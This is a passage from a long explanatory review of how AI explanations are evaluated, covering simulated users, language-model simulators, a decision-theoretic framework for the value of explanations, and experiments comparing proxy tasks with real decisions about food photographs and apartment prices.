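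The researchers' simulated user was a decision tree with at most two yes-or-no questions before each answer. They trained it on ten examples and rounded its input numbers to one significant figure, to imitate the limits of a person in a short study. A second version added up only the two largest weights, to represent someone in a hurry. Both versions did forward simulation, counterfactual simulation, and a compliance check called "forbidden features", in which the user judges whether the model relied on a feature it should not have used.

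The tree did best with faithful explanations on the compliance check and with robust ones on counterfactual simulation. On forward simulation, it did equally well with faithful and sparse explanations, but the hurried version did better with sparse ones. Across the four experimental settings that the researchers chose to repeat with people, there were 17 differences in which one kind of explanation beat another.

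The human version was set in an alien clinic. Participants used measurements such as an alien's glow to judge, for example, whether it was healthy, and the explanation was presented as advice from an "alien researcher". Nobody could have prior knowledge of alien medicine, and the study never mentioned AI. Of 287 recruits, 156 passed the comprehension checks. They studied ten examples and answered 30 test questions.

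Seven of the 17 differences held for these participants as a whole, including all three from the compliance check but none of the five from forward simulation under time pressure. No difference was significantly reversed. With a median of ten people per group, the study would have missed many real effects, so the ten differences that didn't hold don't show that the program was wrong.

13 of the 17 held among the top-scoring half of each group. Nofshin and colleagues looked at this half because some participants seemed to have worked out how to use the explanation, while others seemed to be guessing. On one task, some scores clustered near 30 and others near 15, the score expected from guessing. If half a group scores 30 and the other half 15, the group averages 22.5, but its top half averages 30, a perfect score.

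However, the higher figure, 13 of 17, comes from sorting people by their scores and comparing the best of each group. This narrows the spread within groups, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The figure also shows only what an explanation makes possible for people who find out how to use it. A county that gives a tool to all its caseworkers needs to know the average result, including for those who don't find out how to use the explanation. The study had also excluded 46% of its recruits before computing either figure.

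The test questions also favored agreement. The researchers mostly chose questions that the tree had answered correctly with the best explanation and incorrectly with the others, and added some of other kinds as a safeguard. This is a sensible way to detect an effect with few participants, but it gives little indication of how large the effect would be on ordinary questions.

People also sometimes reached the predicted result in a different way. The program had ranked robust explanations first for counterfactual simulation because they described the general trend, but some participants who were given them did well by ignoring them. The researchers suggest that an explanation that barely changes from case to case is easy to ignore, which leaves people free to work out the pattern from the examples. A developer who looked only at the scores would conclude that people had used the explanations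 as intended.

### Language models as simulators

A language model can read the same text as a human participant and answer immediately, unlike a two-question decision tree, which cannot read a paragraph and must learn every task from scratch. However, the language model's extensive prior knowledge is a problem in an experiment about what an explanation adds.

Poché and colleagues tested this with classification tasks such as labeling film reviews or identifying people's occupations from short biographies. They gave a language model, called the simulator, a description of the task, some examples with the classifier's outputs, and explanations. The simulator then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts. The explanations included word attributions, written reasons, and lists of words standing for concepts that the classifier had apparently learned.

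For three of the four simulators, explanations raised accuracy only slightly over matching prompts without them, and for the fourth they did not help. There was little to gain because the simulator could score well without any information about how the classifier behaved. In one control, the researchers gave it only the task description and the class names, and it still scored above 70% on several balanced datasets, so it must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

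On one set of film reviews, the simulators gave the true sentiment almost every time, whatever else was in the prompt. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. The content of the explanations could also matter little. In a task with dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods had identical average scores, even though one associated "dentist" with words like "teeth" and "Dentistry" and the other listed "Professor" and "Scholarship" as evidence against it.

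Poché and colleagues conclude that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, though they add that their results don't prove the explanations go unused. Explanations made the clearest difference on hard tasks, such as telling anger from annoyance, which fits the idea that simulators rely on their own knowledge when it is good enough.

Replacing the class names with neutral labels such as "Class 1" means that knowing what a dentist does is no longer enough, but it creates the leak mentioned earlier. Poché and colleagues tested a deliberately empty explanation that gave the class name as the concept behind each output. It revealed only which label meant "surgeon", yet it beat every other concept method. Removing the class names from the explanations would not fully solve this, because synonyms would also reveal what the labels mean. The researchers recommend including such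 an empty explanation in every test with hidden names, as a baseline for real methods to beat. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so larger models may behave differently.

An explanation can also supply knowledge of the subject. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, a language model predicted another model's answers to questions about encyclopedia passages. Seeing Llama-3-8B's step-by-step reasoning improved exact predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 percentage points, and improved predictions of other models' answers by 18.2 points on average. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information that was equally useful for predicting other models. In one example, the reasoning included the fact that the passage never mentioned the office in the question. The remaining six points or so are a better estimate of what the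 reasoning revealed about Llama in particular, but an experiment without this comparison would have measured only the full 24-point gain.

The choice of simulator can even determine whether an explanation seems to help or harm. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd behaviors of language models and established their causes by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. One model misstated the range of a function called with "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies, but in only one of 30 after the researchers renamed these to "a" and "b". This gave them thousands of questions with known answers, each about whether a given edit to a given exchange would change the behavior.

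The researchers then trained two models to explain their own behavior, using reports that named the causes of that behavior and the edits used to test them. Five language models acted as simulators, answering the questions with and without the explanations. Before training, the explanations made no difference to the simulators' predictions. After training, the explanations were confident and specific but often wrong. They improved the predictions of the weakest simulators and worsened those of the strongest.

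The same explanation can help one simulator and hurt another. Suppose an explanation points to the right answer 65% of the time. A simulator that would get 55% right unaided gains 10 points by following it, and one that would get 80% right loses 15. Whether the explanation passes the test then depends on how accurate the simulator is without it. Karvonen and colleagues used only language models as simulators, so their results don't show which kind of simulator an experienced caseworker would resemble. An expert who already understands the cases well might become less accurate by following the explanation.

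### What a program can rule out

Simulated studies are often most useful when the program fails. If a capable program trains on 1,000 questions and does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably lacks the information needed to answer them, and 20 people with 15 practice questions are unlikely to find it. SHAP on the furniture question is an example. A program can also expose flaws in the study before anyone pays a participant, such as questions that can be answered without the explanation, explanations that state the answer, or too few cases on the screen to show a pattern.

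Karvonen and colleagues defend their test in a similar way. They admit that it is a proxy, since anyone with access to the model could make the edit and see what happens. But they argue that if a tool fails when the answers are known, that is a bad sign for questions where nobody can check. They found that three tools for reading a language model's internal activity gave no improvement over reading the exchange alone. Their test is close to Baer and colleagues' minimal requirement, except that software takes it.

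Screening explanations with a program will sometimes discard one that would have helped people. The label "patient ID" would alert a doctor, but a program processes it as one more column of numbers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people still learn better than machines in many domains, and in those domains a program's failure is weak evidence that an explanation would not help people.

Even when an explanation does well with both a program and people on the same task, the human studies don't show that the program can stand in for users generally, because their design made participants resemble the program. Chen and colleagues told the furniture participants to set aside anything they knew about prices, and cut the task to two features after people in pilot studies struggled with three or more. Nofshin and colleagues chose aliens so that nobody would have relevant knowledge, removed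 all mention of AI so that trust in it would not interfere, and picked tasks that people could not do properly without the explanation. They did not study overreliance. These choices are good ways to isolate the information in an explanation, but they also remove what a child welfare screener brings to a decision, including knowledge of families, an opinion about the software, and the option of ignoring the score.

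Even a perfect imitation of human participants would not make a proxy task better at predicting decisions. In Buçinca and colleagues' food experiments, people's results on the proxy task did not predict their results on the decision task, so a program that reproduced their proxy answers exactly would have given the same wrong forecast.

Researchers could instead train the program to predict the right decision, such as whether a child was in danger. Its accuracy would then estimate how much someone could learn from the file, the score and the explanation by using them as well as possible. The program would be close to the ideal decision-maker that some researchers use as a benchmark, but it would still not show how a team with ten minutes to read the file would use the same information.

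## What forward simulation leaves out of a decision

An ideal decision-maker is a useful benchmark only if the decision is precisely defined. Decision theory provides a definition, and comparing it with forward simulation shows how much of the screeners' problem a researcher leaves out by asking them to predict the score.

### The parts of a decision problem

The definition that Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) give in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* has the following parts, applied here to child welfare screening:

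- Actions, a: the options the person can choose from. The team can screen the case in or out.
- State, s: a fact that the person doesn't know when choosing and that determines how good the choice was. Here it is whether the child is in danger.
- Utility, u(a, s): a number for how good each action is in each state.
- Prior, p(s): how likely each state is before the person learns anything about this case.
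- Information, v: what the person sees, which is useful to the extent that different states tend to produce different information.

After seeing v, an ideal decision-maker updates the prior using Bayes' rule,

p(s | v) = p(s) × p(v | s) / p(v)

and takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of every 100 referred children are in danger, and that the model gives high scores to 60% of those in danger and 20% of the rest. Then 6 children in danger and 18 who are safe get high scores, so a child with a high score has a 6 in 24, or 25%, chance of being in danger. Suppose also that missing a child in danger is five times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. The expected harm is 0.25 × 5 = 1.25 from screening the case out and 0.75 × 1 = 0.75 from screening it in, so the team should investigate. If the two errors were equally bad, the expected harms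 would be 0.25 and 0.75, and the team should screen out the same child with the same score.

On this definition, a decision is right if it was the best choice given the information, even if it turned out badly. Hullman and colleagues use the example of someone who takes an umbrella because of the forecast, which may have been the right decision even if it stays dry. Similarly, a team that investigates at a 25% chance of danger will usually find nothing, but investigating is still right given the five-to-one costs.

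### What simulation puts in place of each part

| Part | Screening decision | Forward simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Investigate or don't | Name an output |
| State | Whether the child is in danger | The model's output |
| Utility | Depends on the kind of error | One point for each correct prediction |
| Prior | How common danger is among referred children | How common each output is in the test |
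| Information | File, score, explanation and the team's own knowledge | File and explanation, with the score hidden |

The most consequential difference between forward simulation and a real decision is in what the person already knows. Forward simulation asks participants to predict the model's output, which a caseworker can already see. The caseworker still has to find out whether that score is right about this child.

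Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separate three things a person might understand: the true answer, the model's output, and whether the model is wrong. They examined 32 studies with human participants and found that every quantitative measure of understanding concerned one of these. Forward simulation measures understanding of the model's output. But a person making a yes-or-no decision with the output on display needs to know the true answer or whether the model is wrong. Either one gives the other, since a person who knows that a "yes" output is wrong also knows that the true answer is no.

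The usual scoring of simulation tasks also gives all errors equal weight. Predicting a low score when the model gave a high one counts the same as the opposite mistake, although in real work the two errors rarely have equally serious consequences.

The prior changes because researchers choose the test items. Hase and Bansal balanced their items between correct and incorrect model predictions, which suited their test, but a screener who believed a yes-or-no model was wrong half the time would have good reason to ignore it.

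Finally, a person's own knowledge is of no use in forward simulation unless the model reflects it. A screener might know that all of a family's past referrals came from a neighbor with a grudge, which is a reason to discount a high score in the real decision. But the model counts the referrals either way, so a participant who considers the grudge when predicting the model's output may get it wrong.

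Some researchers look for tasks that people know very little about. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) had participants predict whether a model would label a hotel review genuine or fake. People can tell the difference only about 60% of the time, while the study's two models were right about 88% and 90% of the time. Arora and colleagues chose the task partly because participants would have no preconceptions to interfere with simulating the model. A professional, though, may catch the model's mistakes mainly through such preconceptions.

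### A model that is right 80 times in 100

People can be much better at one of the two skills than the other. In an invented example, a model answers 100 yes-or-no cases and gets 80 right. Its users can see each answer but have no knowledge that would help them spot the 20 errors.

The first explanation is a simple rule that the model outputs yes whenever there are three or more past referrals. The rule is accurate, so anyone who reads it can predict all 100 outputs and get a perfect score on a forward simulation test. But it describes the 20 wrong outputs as well as the 80 right ones. Users who follow the model still make 80 correct decisions.

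The second explanation is only a warning that the model is often wrong about cases like this one. It appears on 20 cases, of which 15 are among the model's 20 errors and 5 are cases that the model got right. Users override the model when they see the warning and follow the model otherwise.

| | Model right | Model wrong | What users do | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 5 | 15 | Override | 15 |
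| Not flagged | 75 | 5 | Follow | 75 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | | 90 |

The warning raises the number of correct decisions from 80 to 90, but it doesn't necessarily help anyone predict the model's output. If the model outputs "yes" for half of the cases with a warning and half of those without, knowing whether a case has a warning gives no information about the output.

Being able to simulate a model is neither sufficient nor necessary for better decisions. A study of apartment prices by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues illustrates why it isn't sufficient. Arora and colleagues report that people in that study could simulate a model with two features but could not correct its mistakes.

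Even decision accuracy can mislead if some errors do more harm than others. Suppose the model recommends an investigation in all 20 flagged cases, and the five it got right are children in danger. Users who override the model in these cases prevent 15 unnecessary investigations but miss five children, and accuracy still rises to 90%. If missing a child in danger does five times as much harm as an unnecessary investigation, however, these users have avoided 15 units of harm and caused 25. They should have followed the model, because a flagged child still has a 25% chance of being in danger.

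### How much of the minimal-requirement defence survives

Baer and colleagues argued that an explanation is unlikely to improve people's decisions if it cannot help them predict the model. The warning is a counterexample, unless "explanation" covers only descriptions of how the model works. That is a fair use of the word, since a warning doesn't show why the model gave its output, but a developer who wants better decisions has no reason to consider only explanations in that sense.

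Chen, Feng and colleagues give an argument that partly supports the narrower claim. They consider explanations computed from the model alone, which include LIME and SHAP, and prove two results:

1. If the output is hidden, such an explanation can help a person predict it.
2. If the output is visible, such an explanation cannot improve a person's grasp of the true answer, or of whether the model is wrong, unless the person brings some knowledge of the task.

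The second result holds because the output is assumed to be the model's best guess, so an explanation of the model adds no further information about the world. In the paper's example, an alien who knows no human language sees that a model has highlighted "basketball" in an article it classified as sports. The alien can learn that this string of letters leads the model to output "sports", but can't tell whether that classification is correct.

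A reader may catch a model's error by comparing the highlighted word with what they know, but their knowledge can also be wrong. In one collection of hotel reviews, models treated the word "Chicago" as evidence that a review was fake. Chen, Feng and colleagues point out that this was a real clue, though they first use it as an example of a feature that a sensible person would reject. The fake reviews were about Chicago hotels, and people inventing a stay tend to name the city because they can't supply details such as the street. A reader who overrode the model whenever "Chicago" was highlighted would have made worse decisions.

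On this account, an explanation computed from the model alone can improve decisions only by teaching people something about the model, which they then combine with what they already know. But people can learn something about a model and still be unable to predict its outputs, which is what forward simulation tests. The doctor who spots "patient ID" among the influential features may be in that position.

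In an experiment by Arora and colleagues, some participants saw how much weight a simple model gave to words in the practice reviews. In the test, without the weights, they predicted the model's output correctly 54.5% of the time, about as often as people who had never seen the weights (53.1%). But when asked to edit a review so that the model became less sure of its answer, they reduced its confidence by 8.9 points on average, compared with 5.9 for the others. The researchers suggest that people may pick up a few associations without understanding how they combine. Editing the reviews is still a task about the model rather than the world, but the result shows that people can learn something usable from an explanation that doesn't help them predict the model's output.

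Other researchers make different claims for simulation. In *ALMANACS*, a test of explanations for language models, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) call predictability a necessary condition for an explanation to be faithful and complete. That follows from the definitions, since a faithful and complete account of a model would let a capable reader predict it. But it doesn't establish whether a partial account can improve a decision. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021) goes further and defines the "usefulness" of an explanation by how well people learn to predict the model from it, a definition that makes the warning in the example useless.

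Some decisions depend on what the model will do. *ALMANACS* (Mills and colleagues) tested language models on questions about moral dilemmas, harmful requests and seeking power, deliberately chosen to have no objectively correct answer. Someone deciding whether to release such a model needs to know how it will respond. A rejected loan applicant also needs to know how the model behaves, to learn what would change the result. If an explanation fails a simulation test, that is direct evidence that it won't help these people. In *ALMANACS*, where GPT-4 made the predictions, no explanation method did better on average than giving no explanation.

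### Three values of an explanation

In 2025, Ziyang Guo, Berk Ustun and Jessica Hullman proposed a framework (revised in 2026) for measuring what an explanation contributes to a particular decision. As Hullman writes in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, anyone who proposes an explanation method should name a task it improves and describe how people are supposed to use it.

The framework starts from an ideal agent, who knows how often every piece of information goes with every state and always takes the best action. If the agent sees information V, its expected score is the benchmark:

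R(V) = E over v of [ max over a of E( u(a, s) | v ) ]

In words, take each thing the agent might see, find the best action given that information, and average the resulting utilities by how often each occurs. The baseline is the same agent with only the prior, who has to take one fixed action every time:

R(∅) = max over a of E( u(a, s) )

In the 100-case example, suppose utility is the share of correct decisions and half the true answers are yes. The baseline is 50%, because the agent can do no better than always giving the same answer. The agent scores 80% with the model's output and 90% with both the output and the warning.

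The first of the three values is the theoretic value, R(X) − R(∅), where X is all the information about the case, such as the child's file. It is the most anyone could gain by using the file. If this value is small, even a perfect explanation could not improve decisions much, and the task is poorly suited to testing explanations.

It may seem odd that the explanation itself doesn't appear in this formula. The reason is that an explanation computed from the inputs and the output adds nothing for the ideal agent. Call the explanation z, the case x and the model's output ŷ. A method such as SHAP is a fixed procedure that turns x and ŷ into z. An agent who already has x and ŷ could run the procedure without looking at the explanation, so seeing z doesn't change its beliefs:

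p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ)

If the agent's beliefs stay the same, so do its action and expected score. This is a case of a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing information without further information about the state cannot make it more valuable. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) had already noted that explanations would not change a rational decision-maker's action.

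The same argument applies to the model's output. An ideal screener who had taken in all 461 features, and knew how they relate to danger, would not need the score either. A warning computed from the file would also be redundant, but one that used hospital records outside the file would not be. The result therefore means that any benefit has to come from the ways people fall short of the ideal agent, not that explanations should be abandoned.

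The second value therefore takes account of what people already do. Researchers collect decisions from people who have not seen the explanation. They then work out how well the ideal agent would do if it saw only those decisions, A, and subtract this from the benchmark:

potential human-complementary value = R(X) − R(A)

Using the ideal agent instead of people's own accuracy separates what people have noticed from how well they act on it. If a cautious doctor orders a test for everyone with even slight symptoms, the orders still contain information about who is sick. The difference measures how much useful information in the case is not yet reflected in people's decisions. A variation, R(A and Z) − R(A), measures how much of that missing information the explanation supplies on its own.

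The third, the behavioral value, is how much adding the explanation changes people's average score, and measuring it requires an experiment. It can be negative, and it can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than the baseline. In that case, telling them the base rate might have helped just as much.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman recommend calculating the first two values before paying for an experiment to measure the third. If both are high and the behavioral value is low, people missed a gain that was available to them. The explanation may need a better design, or its users may need training.

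### How an explanation could help an imperfect person

People might misread the case, or read it correctly and still choose badly. An explanation can help with the first problem by making the relevant information easier to find. It can help with the second by helping people judge whether the model's output is right, for instance by checking whether they would have relied on the same features, though they may not make the effort to check.

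*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a decision only to the extent that it lets the person check the answer. In its best example, a program reports that there is a way through a maze and draws the path as its explanation. Finding a path yourself is slow, but tracing one takes seconds, so you can accept the correct answers and spend your effort on the rest. This works even if the drawn path doesn't show how the program found it.

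Fok and Weld compiled 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In five, the explanation let people check the model's answer, and each time people working with the model outperformed both people alone and the model alone. In 21, the explanation did not allow checking, and the combination did not outperform both. In the remaining three it did, but people did just as well with only the model's answer and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld developed their theory to explain these results and did the classifying themselves, so it isn't an independent test.

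Guo, Ustun and Hullman reject the claim as too strong, because an explanation can be correlated with the truth without settling it. The warning in the 100-case example is wrong a quarter of the time and can't settle any single case, yet it adds ten correct decisions. Fok and Weld describe checking as a matter of degree, so they might count the warning as weak verification. That would make the disagreement smaller, but it would then be hard to say in advance which explanations allow enough checking to be worth showing. The framework at least gives a way to estimate this.

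### Chest X-rays and online reviews

The medical example in the framework uses MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of chest X-rays with radiologists' reports. The state is whether the patient has a heart problem, and the action is whether to order a biopsy. The utility is 1 for a biopsy on a sick patient, 0 for a biopsy on a healthy one, and a fixed value between 0 and 1 for no biopsy. Blood tests supplied the true state, which a model predicted from the X-ray. The researchers generated explanations with LIME, with SHAP and by finding similar X-rays.

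The X-rays had a potential human-complementary value of about 0.12, on a scale where a justified biopsy is worth 1, so they contained a good deal of useful information that the human decisions had missed. The explanations supplied little of it on their own. To help, they would have to prompt the doctor to look at the image again. The example can't show whether they would do so, because no doctor saw them. The researchers derived even the human decisions indirectly, by applying a set of rules to the radiologists' reports.

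The evidence from people comes from a reanalysis of two earlier experiments. In the first, by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Their unaided judgments contained only about a fifth of the information an ideal agent could get from the reviews, leaving much room for improvement. Highlighting the words that influenced the model raised accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13), and showing similar reviews raised it by 8 (4 to 11).

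Highlighting words at random raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting gives no information about how the model works, and its interval overlaps considerably with the one for real highlighting, so the content of the explanations may account for only a small part of the gain. Any highlighting may make people more willing to follow a model that is much better at this task than they are, an effect Fok and Weld describe. They list the same experiment as a failure because people with the model did not beat the model alone. The behavioral value instead compares people with and without the explanation, so both verdicts are correct.

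In the second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, participants judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. Most people can do this without help, and nearly all the explanations had close to no potential human-complementary value of their own. The measured effects were also small, ranging from 0 to +1 point for books and from −2 to 0 for beers.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman say their framework would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment. That is plausible, but both results were already public when they did the calculation. A better test would be to design an explanation around the missing information and see whether it works. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) reports an experiment along these lines. Its explanation method, a variant of SHAP, shows how each feature affects the value of the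 information a prediction adds to what people already know. Online participants who saw it alongside an ordinary SHAP explanation improved more than those who saw only the SHAP explanation or no explanation.

### What the framework has to assume

All three values depend on the utility, which someone has to choose. Doctors may regard a missed diagnosis as worse in a young patient than in an old one, and a single table of numbers won't capture that. The framework repeats the calculation for every possible weighting of the two kinds of error and reports the lowest theoretic value. This is safe but not very informative, because the minimum is close to zero. If missing a child at risk were infinitely worse than an unnecessary investigation, an ideal screener would investigate everyone, and no information would be worth anything. Checking only the weightings that the agency considers reasonable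 would be more useful.

An explanation may also show that the utility used to score decisions is wrong. A reader of Hullman's post imagined a loan officer who learns that a model rejected an applicant because being transgender made her job less secure. The officer grants the loan because of what the explanation revealed. If decisions are scored by repayments, the explanation may have made this one worse. Hullman agrees that a full account of explanations should cover cases like this.

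The calculations also require cases whose true state is known. Blood tests provided it for the X-rays, but a county has no equivalent for the children it screens out.

Another assumption is that X includes everything the decision-maker knows. A caseworker who took the phone call may have heard something that isn't in the file. Guo, Ustun and Hullman handle this by checking whether adding people's decisions to the file improves the ideal agent's predictions. If so, people must know something extra, and the researchers add the decisions to the benchmark. This check detects only knowledge that people have already used in their decisions. A caseworker might remember the detail from the phone call only after seeing what the model relied on, and the check would not show that benefit in advance.

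No two X-rays or reviews are identical, so an agent that learned from each one separately would memorize the answers. The researchers avoid this by grouping similar cases, which discards some detail. They acknowledge that the benchmark is then an upper limit only for people who see the grouped information. Participants in the two review experiments read the full text, so the benchmarks for those experiments are estimates rather than strict limits.

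A study that asks people for a decision can still leave out the parts that forward simulation omits. Hullman and colleagues checked 46 recent studies of decisions made with AI. Of the 39 that found fault with people's decisions, only 10 gave participants enough information, in at least one condition, to work out the best decision. If researchers don't tell participants how their decisions will be scored, some will try to avoid missed cases and others will try to avoid false alarms. The researchers then can't tell whether a participant decided badly or was pursuing a different goal.

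## Experiments comparing proxy tasks with actual decisions

A warning could improve people's decisions without helping them predict the model. To learn whether real explanations can do the same, researchers have to test the same explanations on both a proxy task and a decision. Buçinca and colleagues did this with photographs of food, using a separate experiment for each task. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had people do both tasks for the same apartments.

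Buçinca and colleagues concluded that results on proxy tasks did not predict results on actual decisions. The evidence supports this well for participants' reported trust and preferences, but for accuracy it is much weaker than the usual summary suggests.

### The same plates of food, with two questions

All participants in the two food experiments were American adults who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The researchers simulated the AI, which let them choose when it would be wrong. It was right on 75% of the 24 photographs, and its six errors came at the same points for everyone, three in each half of the session.

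Participants who received explanations saw one kind in the first half and the other in the second, in random order. Example-based explanations showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. Rule-like explanations listed the main ingredients that the AI had recognized, and participants had to work out what those implied about fat. An alert participant could use either kind to catch some of the AI's errors. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and the example photographs did not match the plate. In another, the ingredient list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

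In the proxy task, 183 participants saw the true fat content and an explanation, and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 participants judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with explanations, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no help.

| | Proxy, examples | Proxy, ingredients | Decision, examples | Decision, ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
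| Correct answers overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |

The two approximate figures combine the published results for right and wrong recommendations, weighted three to one.

The results in the bottom three rows reverse between the tasks. People who predicted the AI's answers favored the version with examples, while people who made decisions favored the version with ingredient lists. Anyone who used the proxy task to find out which version people would like when making decisions would have chosen the wrong one.

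### What the accuracy results support

The proxy task showed no difference in overall accuracy between examples and ingredient lists, and the decision-makers also did about equally well with either. A developer who ran only the proxy task would have concluded, correctly on average, that the choice doesn't affect accuracy.

Accuracy differed significantly between the two types of explanation only in the quarter of cases where the AI gave bad advice. People answered 63% of these correctly with examples and 48% with ingredient lists. The published test result implies a 95% interval of roughly 4 to 26 percentage points for the gap, so it is probably real but could be small. When the advice was good, people did slightly better with ingredient lists (81% to 78%), but the difference was not statistically significant. Catching bad advice is often the reason for keeping a person involved, so the gap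 in those cases could matter a lot even though overall accuracy was nearly the same.

The proxy task did not show this difference. When the AI was wrong, participants predicted its answer correctly 40% of the time with examples and 41% with ingredient lists, and with 183 people the study would very likely have detected a gap of 15 points. But in these cases the decision-maker has to notice that the AI is wrong, while the proxy participants already had the right answer on the screen and had to work out whether the AI would get it wrong.

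Showing participants the right answer also let them use the shortcut that Hase and Bansal had prevented by balancing their test items. Someone who ignored the explanations and always predicted the true answer would have scored 75%, while the participants averaged 64%. The experiment also had no round of predictions without explanations, so its proxy scores don't show how much people learned from either kind of explanation. A more careful simulation test might have found a difference between the two kinds, so the result doesn't show that forward simulation fails in general.

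A more basic limit is that the food experiments tested only two kinds of explanation, so they provide only one comparison on each task. They can show that the two tasks sometimes give different results, but not how often. To estimate how well proxy scores predict decision scores, researchers would need to test many explanation methods on both tasks and see whether the methods that do well on one also do well on the other.

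The two experiments differed in more than the question participants answered. They had different participants, and Buçinca and colleagues don't describe assigning people to them at random. The proxy participants earned $2 and the decision-makers $5. The proxy screen showed the true fat content, while the decision screen showed a recommendation with explanations worded to support it. Any of these differences could have contributed to the reversal in trust and preference.

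Buçinca and colleagues report, in one sentence and without figures, that they repeated both experiments with an almost identical setup and that the same main results were significant. This makes chance a less likely explanation, which matters because the key group has only 65 people. But a repeat with the same design would also reproduce any effect of the differences in pay or in what was on the screen.

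The decision experiment measured the incremental effect of the explanations, which the proxy task could not. People answered 46% of the questions correctly without help, 68% with only the recommendation, and 74% with the recommendation and an explanation. The 6-point gain from adding explanations was statistically significant (p = 0.02). However, the test appears to treat 2,016 answers as independent when they came from 84 people, only 19 of whom saw the recommendation alone. Someone who knows a lot about food will do well on many photographs, so the test understates the uncertainty. People who had both the recommendation and an explanation did no better than the AI would have done alone.

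### Mental effort

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the reversal to the effort each task demands. They draw on psychology research finding that people avoid mental effort when they can, even in serious matters such as medical diagnosis. Predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, whereas someone judging a plate of food can glance at the recommendation and agree.

The mental effort each kind of explanation required may explain most of the results. Proxy participants rated the ingredient lists as slightly more demanding than the examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a scale from 1 to 5), and 61% said the lists took more thought. Since they had to work through the explanations either way, they preferred the easier kind. The researchers suspect that many decision-makers found the lists too demanding, skipped them and accepted the recommendation, which would explain why they caught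 fewer errors. Decision-makers may also have trusted the lists more because they took a list of ingredients as a sign of competence.

The account is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. Buçinca and colleagues asked about mental demand only in the proxy task, where the difference in ratings was small, and did not report how long decision-makers looked at the explanations. Decision-makers may instead have looked at both kinds of explanation equally, but found a photograph of the wrong food easier to spot than a wrong word in a list. If people skip explanations, a developer should find a way to make them look, but if some explanations make errors hard to see, the developer should change the explanation.

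One way to get people to examine a recommendation is to have them commit to an answer first. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people made the most accurate decisions when they had to record a preliminary judgment before seeing the recommendation. If the recommendation differs from their answer, they have a reason to find out why. The review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence* describes related work on how people weigh the effort of paying attention against its benefits. It cites one study in which explanations made people more willing to accept advice whether or not it was correct, and another that found situations in which explanations reduced overreliance. Both results are possible if people check an explanation when checking takes little effort or a mistake would have serious consequences.

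### Eleven people thinking aloud

The researchers then had 11 people, mostly graduate students, think aloud while doing the decision task in person. The researchers expected the same preferences as in the online decision experiment, but the answers resembled those of the proxy group. Eight of the 11 preferred the examples, nine said they trusted them more, and ten found them easier to understand.

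The students also worked through the two kinds of explanation differently. With examples, one student often formed a judgment first and then used the recommendation to confirm it. Students tended to assess the explanation and the recommendation before deciding when they were given ingredient lists. One said the lists made them think more and rely more on their own experience of what is fatty.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking made people attend to explanations they would otherwise have skipped, so that a decision task began to work like a proxy task. If so, asking people to think aloud while they make a decision may change the decision. That would be a serious problem for a standard research method, but the evidence here is slight. If people had no real preference, more than a fifth of such studies would still produce a split of eight to three or wider. Graduate students in a laboratory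 also differ from online workers in ways unrelated to speaking.

Many of the students said the examples made errors easier to identify, yet they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when examples accompanied them. Some hadn't noticed that the main photograph showed a different food, and others thought it was close enough. Online, by contrast, participants made fewer of these mistakes when they saw examples. With only 11 people, the difference may just be noise, but it is a reason not to treat the advantage of examples as settled.

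### Predicting the model and then the price

The apartment experiments avoid several of these problems. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four experiments with a total of about 3,800 online participants, and registered their main hypotheses in advance. In the first two, every participant who had a model provided both measurements, first predicting the model's output for an apartment and then, after seeing that output, estimating the apartment's price.

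The apartments were on the Upper West Side of New York, and a linear model predicted what each had sold for. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The groups with a model also saw the same predictions, but differed in whether they were told that the model used two of the facts or all eight, and in whether they could see how it weighted them. People who saw the inside of the two-feature model had this formula in front of them:

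predicted price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This is about as favorable to simulation as an explanation can be. The formula is the model itself, so anyone willing to do the arithmetic could predict the output exactly. The researchers recorded three distances for each apartment. Write m for the model's prediction, g for the participant's guess at that prediction, e for the participant's own price estimate, and a for the actual price:

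- simulation error = |m − g|
- deviation from the model = |m − e|
- error in the price estimate = |a − e|

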